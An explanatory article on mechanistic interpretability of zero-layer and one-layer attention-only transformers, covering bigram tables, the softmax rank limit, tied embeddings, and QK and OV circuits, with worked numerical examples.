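# Zero-layer and one-layer transformers: bigrams, skip-trigrams and what the smallest language models teach

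## Background: next-token prediction and the simplified models

Zero-layer and one-layer transformers are the smallest versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A full-size transformer passes text through dozens of layers. A zero-layer transformer has none, so it predicts the next piece of text from the current piece alone. The layer in a one-layer transformer lets it use earlier pieces too. These models are not much use as products, but researchers build them because they are small enough for a person to work out what they compute from the numbers stored inside them. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

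The standard account of zero-layer and one-layer transformers is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from the AI company Anthropic (December 2021). In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied models with zero, one and two attention layers. They started with the smallest because modern models are so large and complex that working up from simple cases seemed most fruitful.

### From a token to a prediction

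A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In practice the units are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or symbols. Most common English words are one token each, but other languages tend to need more tokens per word. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words and takes 27 tokens. The model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and receives each token only as a position in that list.

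Take the text "So long and thanks for" and follow its last token, "for", through a transformer. The token enters as a one-hot vector t, a column of zeros with a single 1 at the place of "for" in the vocabulary. Multiplying t by the embedding matrix W_E picks out one column of that matrix:

x = W_E t

This column is the token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers learned during training. It is the same wherever "for" occurs, so at this point the vector x holds no information about the rest of the sentence.

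Each layer in turn takes the vector as input, computes an output and adds it to the vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers. Almost all the algebra for small models uses this fact.

A standard transformer layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and it does so through units called attention heads. For each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

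q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query q_i with the key k_j of every position j up to and including i. Later positions are off limits, since a model that could see the next token would have nothing to predict. The head then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, using a function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 over three positions become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for all pairs of positions make up the attention pattern, A. With the weights in hand, the head averages the value vectors and multiplies by a fourth matrix to get back to the length of the residual stream:

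r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,  output at i = W_O r_i

In the example, a head at "for" might put most of its weight on "thanks" and carry information about "thanks" to the position where the model predicts the next token. Position i is the destination and position j is the source.

A layer runs several heads in parallel. Textbooks usually stack the vectors r from all the heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which shows that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' individual outputs. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Stacking makes the code faster, but writing the output as a sum lets researchers study one head at a time.

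The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Because of the non-linear function, an MLP can't be collapsed into a single matrix.

At the top, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector at "for" into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Softmax, the same function as before, converts them to probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words:

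| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits doesn't change them. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by e, about 2.7. So when several parts of a model each add to a token's logit, their effects on its odds multiply.

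The cross-entropy loss measures how bad a language model's prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy example, the loss is about 0.82 if "all" comes next and about 2.5 if "that" comes next. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 every time. Training adjusts all the matrices, a little at a time, to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

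### The simplified models

Elhage and colleagues analyzed small, trained transformers. These typically have 12 attention heads per layer, with query, key and value vectors of 64 numbers each. The residual stream is as long as all the heads in a layer combined, which is 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. One example in the paper has 32 heads of size 128, so its residual stream has 4,096 numbers. The models process up to 2,048 tokens at once and have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

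With vectors written as columns, a matrix of shape m × n turns a vector of length n into one of length m. The six matrices then have these shapes, where d_model is the length of the residual stream, d_head the length of a head's internal vectors and n_vocab the size of the vocabulary:

| Matrix | Shape | Typical size | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | d_model × n_vocab | 768 × 50,000 | token to embedding |
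| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | residual stream to query, key, value |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | head's result back to residual stream |
| W_U | n_vocab × d_model | 50,000 × 768 | residual stream to logits |

Every head has its own W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. (Jurafsky and Martin write vectors as rows, so everything is transposed in their notation.) The embedding and unembedding have about 38 million weights each, while all 12 heads of an attention layer have about 2.4 million in total. Most of a one-layer model's weights are therefore in the embedding and unembedding, which the zero-layer model also has.

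The biggest simplification is that these transformers are attention-only, meaning they have no MLPs. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters (the trained numbers) in a standard transformer, so Elhage and colleagues are right to call this a very substantive change. They give two reasons for it. First, earlier attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks had dealt with image models, which have nothing like attention heads, so it made sense to study heads in isolation, where the mathematics is clean. Second, they had had much less success in understanding MLPs, and they describe the omission as a major weakness of the work. Findings about such models may not carry over to full-size ones.

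"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes its remaining simplifications as superficial. One is to leave out biases, the constant vectors that a layer may add after multiplying by a matrix. An ordinary matrix can do the same job if each vector has an extra entry that always equals one. In an attention-only model, biases mostly amount to a fixed bonus or penalty on each logit anyway.

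The main equations also leave out position. Many transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding, which makes information about word order available throughout the network. The Anthropic models add it only when a head computes its queries and keys. Word order can therefore affect which tokens a head attends to, but not the information it copies from them. The equations also omit the division of attention scores by the square root of d_head. This is harmless because W_Q can absorb the constant factor.

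Layer normalization takes more explaining. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a standard transformer rescales the vector to keep its entries in a range that makes training stable:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean.) Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, and β is a bias, so all three can merge into the next matrix. Division by σ can't be merged this way because σ depends on x. But σ is a single number for each position, so dividing by it before or after multiplying by a matrix gives the same result. Elhage and colleagues therefore fold everything else into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as a variable scaling of the terms that pass through it.

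This works well for a one-layer model. The input to the attention layer is just a token embedding, so normalizing every column of W_E in advance removes the problem there. The scaling just before the unembedding remains, but it multiplies all the contributions at a position by the same factor. This makes the prediction sharper or flatter without changing the relative sizes of the contributions.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later tested how much the scaling matters in bigger models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they took the GPT-2 language models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced σ with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, with further training in between. On their cleanest test set, the loss was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. This suggests that a language model can do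 without the variable scaling if it is trained further as the scaling is removed.

Ignoring the scaling in a model that still has it is riskier. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues estimated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit while holding σ fixed, and the estimates were off by about 49% of the average true effect. Numbers of that kind are rough guides in a deep model. (The same paper lists the Anthropic models among those trained without layer normalization. That appears to be a slip, since the 2021 appendix describes models that normalize at every read from the residual stream.)

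### Bigrams, trigrams and skip-trigrams

The vocabulary for describing what small transformers store is older than neural language models. A bigram is a sequence of two words, such as "The water", and a trigram is a sequence of three, such as "The water of". The general term is n-gram. People also use these words for the simple language models that one can build by counting such sequences. A bigram model estimates the probability of the next word from the current word alone:

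P(next word | current word) = count(current word, next word) / count(current word)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. The model uses only the current word to predict the next one. A trigram model uses the last two words, which helps, but it still ignores anything further back.

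A skip-trigram also involves three tokens, but it allows a gap after the first. Elhage and colleagues write the pattern as "A … B C", where A is the source token, which a head attends to, B is the destination token, which is the current token, and C is the output token, whose logit changes. C always directly follows B, while A can be anywhere earlier in the context. An example is "keep … in mind". In "keep the deadline in", the current token is "in", and the earlier "keep" makes "mind" a more likely continuation. A trigram model would miss this connection because it uses only "deadline in" to predict the next token. A skip-trigram also differs from a trigram model in that it adjusts C's logit instead of storing a probability for C, and the transformer adds up many such adjustments before it makes a prediction.

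The name "skip-trigram" follows the "skip-gram" model in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), a paper on learning vectors for words. The skip-gram model takes one word as input and predicts the words up to ten places before or after it. Both ideas use the fact that words can be informative about each other across a gap. The skip-gram model uses context from both sides and works with pairs of words, while a transformer's skip-trigram uses only earlier context, and its effect depends on the current token as well as the earlier one.

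## No attention layers: a table of bigram statistics

A zero-layer model looks up the embedding of the current token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. If t is the one-hot vector for the current token, the logits for the next token are

logits = W_U W_E t

Elhage and colleagues write the model as T = W_U W_E. This product is a square matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and t picks out the current token's column. The whole model is therefore equivalent to a lookup table. For example, the column for "the" contains the logit of each token that could follow it, and softmax turns those logits into probabilities.

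The model makes the same prediction after "the" in every sentence, because without attention it can't use information from other positions. Adding MLPs could change this prediction, but couldn't make it depend on earlier tokens. Adding a position vector to each embedding would let the prediction vary with the position of "the" in the text, but not with the tokens before it.

### The best possible table

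Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss. To find the lowest loss a zero-layer model can reach, group all the positions in the training text by their current token. Let P(b) be the share of positions where the current token is b, P(c | b) the share of those where c comes next, and Q(c | b) the model's probability for c after b. The average loss is

L = −Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c | b) log Q(c | b)

Adding and subtracting log P(c | b) splits this into two parts:

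L = Σ_b P(b) (H_b + D_b)

H_b = −Σ_c P(c | b) log P(c | b)

D_b = Σ_c P(c | b) log [P(c | b) / Q(c | b)]

H_b, the entropy of the token after b, depends only on the text. D_b, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. By Gibbs' inequality, it is never negative, and it is zero only if Q(c | b) = P(c | b) for every c. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, use this inequality for models that see the whole preceding text, and a zero-layer model is the special case where the context is one token. The lowest possible loss for a zero-layer model is Σ_b P(b) H_b, the conditional entropy of the next token given the current one. To do better on the same text, a model needs information from earlier tokens.

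The logits that reach this minimum follow from the definition of softmax. The log of a softmax probability is the logit minus the log of the denominator, and the denominator is the same for every next token. So the model's probabilities are correct exactly when

logit(c | b) = log P(c | b) + k_b

where k_b is any constant for the current token b. Because k_b can differ from column to column, a logit of 5 in the column for "the" and a logit of 5 in the column for "of" can stand for very different probabilities.

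Suppose that only three tokens ever follow "the", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Here are the logits with k_b = 0 and with k_b = 3:

| Next token | Probability | Logit, k_b = 0 | Logit, k_b = 3 | Exponential of the latter | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | −0.51 | 2.49 | 12.05 | 0.6 |
| same | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.80 | 6.03 | 0.3 |
| other | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.70 | 2.01 | 0.1 |

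The exponentials add up to 20.09, and dividing each by that total gives back the original probabilities. The average loss after "the" is 0.90, the entropy of the three probabilities. A model that assigned too much probability to "first", with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three tokens, would have an average loss of 1.05.

The example leaves out the tokens that never follow "the". Their probability is zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity, so no finite logit is exactly right. A very low logit comes close, but there are so many of these tokens that their negligible individual probabilities can add up. With k_b = 0 and a logit of −10 for each of the other 49,997 tokens, those tokens would together take about 69% of the probability, and the probability of "first" would fall from 0.6 to 0.18. At −20, they would take only about 0.01%.

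A text of a billion tokens has fewer than a billion adjacent pairs, so it leaves at least 1.5 billion of the table's 2.5 billion cells empty. A pair missing from that text can still occur in new text, and if the model had given it zero probability, the loss there would be infinite.

### The rank limit

A zero-layer model computes the table's entries from W_E and W_U instead of storing each one separately. At width 768 and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two matrices have about 77 million parameters and the table has 2.5 billion entries, or roughly one parameter for every 33 entries.

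Each logit is the dot product of two vectors of length 768, the embedding of the current token and the row of W_U for the next token. Every column of the table is therefore a sum of the 768 columns of W_U, weighted by the entries of the current token's embedding, so the table has rank at most 768. The log-probabilities can have rank 769, because softmax subtracts a separate constant from each column. If the true table of log-probabilities has rank above 769, the model must get at least one column wrong, however long it trains.

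Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* and proved it for any language model that ends in an unembedding and a softmax. They were concerned with models that read long contexts, where the table has a column for every possible context. The bigram table has only one column per token, but it still has far more than 768 columns.

The limit is less severe than it seems. Godey and Artzi proved that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This could work by placing the unembedding vectors of all the tokens around a circle and pointing each embedding towards its token's most likely successor. That successor gets the largest dot product, and making the embedding longer raises the successor's probability from 1/50,000 towards 1. However, the tokens ranked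 just below it will be whichever ones are nearby on the circle, even if they hardly ever come next. With more dimensions, the model can represent the rest of the column more accurately.

A model may also fail to learn a table that it can represent. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer of width 576 on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token, so a bigram table is enough to predict it. With a vocabulary of 16,384, a sample from the trained model repeated its token correctly. With 131,072, the sample was a jumble, and no learning rate they tried fixed this, although each token appeared about 300 times in training. They attribute the failure to the unembedding, which compresses the error signal from up to 131,072 numbers, one per logit, to 576 before it reaches the rest of the model. Their model had layers, so the result may not carry over exactly to a zero-layer model,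 but the same compression affects how the embedding learns.

### The parallel with word embeddings

Levy and Goldberg had already found a compressed table of this kind in an older method, the skip-gram model, which learns word vectors by predicting nearby words. Their paper, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), analyzed a popular version that uses negative sampling. This version gives each word one vector as a word and another as a context, and it learns to distinguish real word-context pairs from random ones, with k random pairs for every real one. It assigns each pair a probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) of being real, where x is the dot product of the pair's two vectors.

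Let n(w, c) be the number of times that w and c occur together, n(w) and n(c) their separate counts, and N the total number of pairs. The part of the training objective that depends on x is

n(w, c) log σ(x) + k [n(w) n(c) / N] log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives e^x = n(w, c) N / [k n(w) n(c)], and so

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. The method never builds a table of PMI values, but multiplying its two sets of vectors together produces such a table. The derivation of this result assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for each cell to take its best value independently of the others. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) later derived the same factorization without that assumption.

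The connection to the zero-layer model is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

log P(c | b) = PMI(b, c) + log P(c)

so the ideal bigram table is a table of PMI values for adjacent tokens, plus a bonus for next tokens that are common overall. Levy and Goldberg also analyzed a second method, noise-contrastive estimation, and found that its vectors multiply out to log P(w | c) − log k. If the context is the preceding token, this is the zero-layer optimum with the same constant in every column.

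When the vectors are too short to fit every cell, the training objective determines which cells are fitted accurately. Skip-gram's objective gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than to errors on rare ones. Using 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Levy and Goldberg compared skip-gram training with singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard method of low-rank approximation, which weights all cells equally. With 1,000 dimensions and 15 random pairs for each real one, skip-gram training came within 6% of the best possible value of skip-gram's objective, while SVD was off by 265%. They suggest this is because most cells are empty, so SVD mainly fits zeros.

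The zero-layer model has a similar preference for frequent pairs. For small errors in the logits, the extra loss after token b is about

½ P(b) × (variance of the errors in column b, weighting each next token c by P(c | b))

The weight of a cell is therefore P(b) P(c | b), the frequency of the bigram. An error on a pair that makes up one in a thousand bigrams matters about a thousand times as much as the same error on a pair that makes up one in a million.

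The compressed table should therefore best preserve frequent pairs and patterns that many tokens share. "The", "a" and "this" all tend to come before nouns and adjectives, so their columns are similar and a few dimensions can represent all of them. A pairing peculiar to two rare tokens is more likely to be dropped, because keeping it reduces the loss only slightly and it doesn't fit the shared pattern.

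Some of that loss is useful. If a rare noun never follows "this" in the training text but behaves like other nouns, its vector will resemble theirs, and the model will give it a reasonable probability after "this", where a table of raw counts would give it zero. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a full n-gram table, which has no rank limit but has so many parameters that it overfits.

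How much the rank limit costs in practice is less clear, and the evidence mostly comes from models that see more than one token:

- *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that vectors of about 300 dimensions closely approximate the PMI table, so much of the structure in word co-occurrence is low-rank.
- Yang and colleagues got around the limit by averaging the probabilities from several softmaxes. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test set, this lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of a recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4. That is a drop of about 0.05 in the loss.
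- Godey, Villemonte de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, froze trained models and fitted new unembeddings of various ranks. They concluded that the unembedding isn't a major bottleneck for wide models but may hurt narrow ones.
- *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that logits of rank 2,560 can fit the next-token frequencies in its test sample well. A model of that width with 2.8 billion parameters doesn't fit them nearly as well as its rank would allow.

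On this evidence, a zero-layer model of width 768 probably loses some bigram information because of its rank limit, but much less than the ratio of 33 to 1 suggests. In wide models, the limit seems to explain only a small part of the error.

### The direct path in deeper models

The table doesn't disappear when a model has layers. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the logits become

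logits = W_U W_E t + W_U × (sum of the layers' outputs)

The first term is the direct path, which has the same form in every transformer and depends only on the current token. When a model has layers, they can supply parts of the bigram table too, so Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path as a kind of residual that tends to represent whatever bigram statistics the rest of the model leaves out.

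"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives the example of "Obama" often following "Barack", which no general rule of grammar predicts. Suppose the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" should be 9 higher than that of a typical token, and the layers already add 3 to every surname after a first name. The direct path then only has to add the remaining 6. Someone who read W_U W_E as the full bigram table would underestimate how strongly the model predicts "Obama".

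The gap can be large in full-size models, since *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) found that the parameters needed for bigram predictions are mostly in the first MLP layer. The role of each component can also change during training, as models typically learn bigrams before more complicated patterns.

The unembedding W_U maps a token's embedding to predictions for the next token. Despite its name, it doesn't undo W_E. If it did, W_U W_E would map each token back to itself, and the model would predict "Barack" after "Barack". An exact inverse is impossible anyway, because a matrix of rank 768 can't equal the identity matrix on 50,000 tokens.

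Measurements on a larger model agree with this. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the two matrices in a version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The cosine similarity between a token's embedding and its unembedding vector averaged 0.012, which is almost perpendicular, so the direct path in that model does very little, on average, to make a token predict itself.

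### Tied embeddings

Some models use one matrix for both jobs by setting W_U = W_E^T, the transpose of W_E. This is known as weight tying. The direct-path table is then W_E^T W_E, and the logit of c after b is the dot product of their two embeddings:

logit(c | b) = e_c · e_b = e_b · e_c = logit(b | c)

The table is symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama", even though only "Barack Obama" is common. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of "The", which often follows a full stop but rarely comes before one.

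Equal logits don't force equal probabilities, because softmax normalizes each column separately. A zero-layer model could make "Barack" unlikely after "Obama" by raising other logits in the column for "Obama", such as the one for "said". But symmetry would also raise the logit for "Obama" in the column for "said", so the model would overestimate how often "Obama" follows "said".

A short argument shows that the errors can't all cancel. Let Z_b be the softmax denominator for column b. Symmetry implies

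Z_b Q(c | b) = Z_c Q(b | c)

for every pair. Suppose that the model's probabilities were all correct, so that Q = P. Summing both sides over b would give Σ_b Z_b P(c | b) = Z_c. The token frequencies satisfy the same equation (apart from the ends of texts), since the frequency of c is the sum of its frequencies after each possible b. If it is possible to get from any token to any other through a chain of bigrams, the equation has only one solution up to scale, so Z_b must be proportional to P(b). Substituting this into the first equation gives P(b) P(c | b) = P(c) P(b | c). In words, "b c" would have to occur exactly as often as "c b". A tied zero-layer model can therefore match the bigram statistics only of a text in which every pair is as common as its reverse.

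Tying also pushes tokens towards predicting themselves. The logit of a token after itself is the squared length of its embedding, and the squared distance between two embeddings can't be negative, so

e_b · e_b + e_c · e_c ≥ 2 e_b · e_c

At least one of the two squared lengths must then be at least as large as the shared logit, so in a tied zero-layer model, either "Barack Barack" is at least as likely as "Barack Obama", or "Obama Obama" is at least as likely as "Obama Barack".

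Tying is attractive mainly because it saves parameters. It would halve the size of a zero-layer model, and the two matrices still make up over 73% of Pythia 70M, a small open model. Symmetry is also less of a problem in a model with layers, because the layers can correct the direct path. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, and Nanda thinks tying has no significant effect on performance, though he dislikes it in principle.

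Lopardo and colleagues found evidence that tying the embedding and unembedding matrices does have a drawback. They compared the tied matrix of one OLMo-1B model with the two separate matrices of another, after fitting the best linear map between them. The tied matrix was closer to the unembedding (an average cosine similarity of 0.72) than to the embedding (0.53). The two models were trained on different versions of the data, but a second pair of models showed the same pattern. The unembedding receives much larger gradients early in training, and scaling up the gradients on the embedding side reduced the bias toward the unembedding. So a tied matrix serves mostly to predict the next token, and gives the first layers less suitable input vectors. Developers now tend to tie the matrices only where saving parameters matters most. The Qwen3 family, for example, ties them in models of up to 4 billion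 parameters and uses separate matrices from 8 billion up.

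## One attention layer: how a head produces skip-trigrams

A zero-layer model makes the same prediction after "in" whether the text is "keep it in" or "she lives in". With an attention layer, the predictions can differ because heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model can still be read as a collection of lookup tables. The direct path supplies a bigram table, as before, and each head adds two tables that together produce skip-trigrams. The tables can be derived from the weights in a few lines of algebra.

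### Heads add their outputs

A layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, although Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, originally wrote it as one large matrix multiplying the stacked result vectors. With two heads, labelled by superscripts,

[W_O^1  W_O^2] × [r^1 stacked on r^2] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2

With any number of heads, the residual stream at position i after the attention layer is therefore

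x_i + Σ_h W_O^h r_i^h

where x_i = W_E t_i is the embedding of the token at that position.

In a one-layer model, every head reads the token embeddings and no head reads another head's output. Deleting one head removes its term from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. This is what it means for the heads to be independent. (If the model normalizes the residual stream before the unembedding, deleting a head also changes the common scaling factor.)

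Training adjusts all the heads together, so what each one learns depends on the others. If one head already makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", learning the same pattern in a second head does little to improve the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues warn that a head may have a weight of zero for a pattern just because another head covers it.

Two heads whose outputs are added together can do more than either can alone. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences that contain two names and then repeat one of them. The model has to give the name that appeared only once, so the answer after "John Mary Mary" is "John". A one-layer model with a single head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while one with two heads was always right.

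Adhikari compared each head's output with the embeddings of the two names. One head's output pointed mostly along their sum, and the other's mostly along their difference, so the total was roughly

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

and the incorrect name cancelled out. The split was not perfectly clean, since the second head's output also had a component along the sum. The task had only 60 possible sequences and the model saw all of them in training, so the experiment shows what two heads can represent but not whether they would generalize.

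### From a product to a sum of paths

The next step is to simplify each head. A head averages the value vectors W_V x_j using its attention weights, then multiplies by W_O. Each attention weight A_ij is a single number, so it can move past the matrices:

W_O r_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The attention weights determine how much the head takes from each position, while the matrix W_O W_V determines what it takes and how it writes the result into the residual stream. At the typical sizes, this matrix is 768 × 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head moves passes through a vector of length 64.

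This form is used only for analysis, because multiplying a vector by the full 768 × 768 matrix takes 589,824 multiplications, while multiplying by W_V and then W_O takes 98,304.

The whole model is now a product of three factors, one each for the unembedding, the attention layer and the embedding:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_O^h W_V^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

In A ⊗ W, where ⊗ is the tensor product, A mixes information across positions and W acts on the vector at each position separately. Id is the identity, so Id ⊗ W_E embeds every token without moving information between positions. The standalone Id in the middle factor represents the residual stream carrying the embeddings past the heads.

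When two tensor products multiply, the left sides multiply each other and so do the right sides. Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E)

Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion trick. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from the input tokens to the logits. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 routes, one through each head and a direct path that bypasses the heads.

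Nine months earlier, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived the same kind of sum for attention networks of any depth in *Attention is not all you need*. They proved that when attention layers are stacked without MLPs or a residual stream, the vectors at all positions quickly become identical, under certain bounds on the weights. They argued that real transformers avoid this because the residual stream adds shorter paths, including one that skips every layer, which in a one-layer model is the bigram table.

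The tensor-product formula covers all positions at once. The logits at a single position i are an ordinary sum:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

Each one-hot vector t_j picks out one column of the matrix in front of it. The direct path therefore contributes the column for the current token. Each head contributes a weighted average of columns, one for each token so far.

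The average includes j = i, because a head can attend to the current token. When it does, the column it adds depends only on that token, as the direct path's column does. Heads can therefore supply some of the bigram statistics that the direct path leaves out.

For an attention-only model without layer normalization, the sum gives exactly the same logits as running the model. The same is true with layer normalization after the adjustments described earlier.

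### The QK and OV circuits

Each head's term contains an attention pattern and a product of four matrices. The product is the OV circuit:

OV = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Read from right to left, the matrix product embeds a source token, computes its value vector, writes the result to the residual stream and converts it to logits. The product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "mind" and column "keep" is the amount the head would add to the logit of "mind" if it put all its attention on "keep".

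The attention pattern comes from a second table. Before the softmax, the score between destination i and source j is the dot product of a query and a key:

q_i · k_j = (W_Q W_E t_i)^T (W_K W_E t_j) = t_i^T (W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E) t_j

The matrix between the two one-hot vectors is the QK circuit. Its entry in row "in" and column "keep" is the score that "keep" gets when "in" is the current token.

A one-layer model with a single head thus has three tables, each joining a different pair of tokens in the skip-trigram "A … B C":

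| Table | Formula | Row | Column | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | W_U W_E | output token C | current token B | logit of C after B |
| QK circuit | W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E | destination token B | source token A | score for attending from B to A |
| OV circuit | W_U W_O W_V W_E | output token C | source token A | change in the logit of C if A gets all the attention |

To find skip-trigrams, pick a source token and look at its column in both of the head's tables. Suppose that the "keep" column of the QK circuit has a high score for "in", and the "keep" column of the OV circuit has a high value for "mind". The head then implements "keep … in mind". In a given text, the size of the effect is

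change in the logit of C = (attention weight from B to A) × (OV entry for C and A)

The destination token affects only the attention weight. If "in" and "at" both attend to "keep" with a weight of 0.5, the head adds the same values to the logits in both cases. Only the direct path links the current token to the next one.

Scores in different rows can't be compared directly, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row. Adding 10 to every score in the row for "in" wouldn't change the attention pattern. A score of 4 in that row can therefore lead to a very different weight from a score of 4 in the row for "at".

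The QK table also leaves out position. In the Anthropic models, with embeddings e and position vectors p, the full score between token b at position i and token a at position j is

(e_b + p_i)^T W_Q^T W_K (e_a + p_j)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One is the QK circuit's entry for b and a. The others involve positions and let a head favour, for example, the previous token, whatever it is. Rotary embeddings, a common alternative, change the query and key matrices according to position, so each distance between the two tokens in effect has its own QK table.

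*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* marks the same division in its diagrams of a larger model.

That 2026 paper represents a two-block transformer as a graph and gives the query and key computations their own nodes. These nodes have incoming edges but no outgoing ones, because queries and keys affect only where a head attends.

The tables are far too big to read in full. At typical sizes each has 2.5 billion entries, and a model with 12 heads has 25 tables, or 62.5 billion entries, computed from about 79 million parameters. There is no need to build them, because every entry in a head's OV circuit is the dot product of two vectors of length 64, a row of W_U W_O and a column of W_V W_E. Storing those two matrices takes 6.4 million numbers. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the tables in this factored form whenever possible.

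The factors also limit a head's OV table to a rank of at most 64, while the direct path's table can have rank 768, so a head has even less room for pairings that don't fit a wider pattern.

### A worked example: "keep it in"

This example uses a one-layer model with a single head and the context "keep it in". The numbers below are invented, the model ignores position, and the next token can only be "the", "mind" or "bay".

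The current token is "in", so its row of the QK circuit supplies the attention scores. Their exponentials add up to 56.60, so softmax gives these weights:

| Source token | Score from "in" | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 4 | 54.60 | 0.965 |
| it | 0 | 1.00 | 0.018 |
| in | 0 | 1.00 | 0.018 |

Next comes the OV circuit. The column for "keep" has a 3 for "mind", a 3 for "bay" and a 0 for "the". The columns for "it" and "in" contain only zeros. The head therefore adds

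- to "mind": 0.965 × 3 + 0.018 × 0 + 0.018 × 0 = 2.89
- to "bay": 0.965 × 3 + 0.018 × 0 + 0.018 × 0 = 2.89
- to "the": 0

The direct path's column for "in" has logits of 2 for "the", 0 for "mind" and −2 for "bay". Without the head, the exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 1.00 and 0.14, which add up to 8.52. With the head, they are 7.39, 18.07 and 2.44, which add up to 27.90. Dividing by the totals gives the probabilities:

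| Next token | Direct path | Head | Total logit | Probability without head | Probability with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| mind | 0 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| bay | −2 | 2.89 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The head has made "mind" the most likely next token. Its odds relative to "the" are about 18 times higher than before, since e^2.89 is about 18. The probability of "the" has fallen even though its logit hasn't changed. "Bay" has become more likely too, an unwanted side effect that trained models also show.

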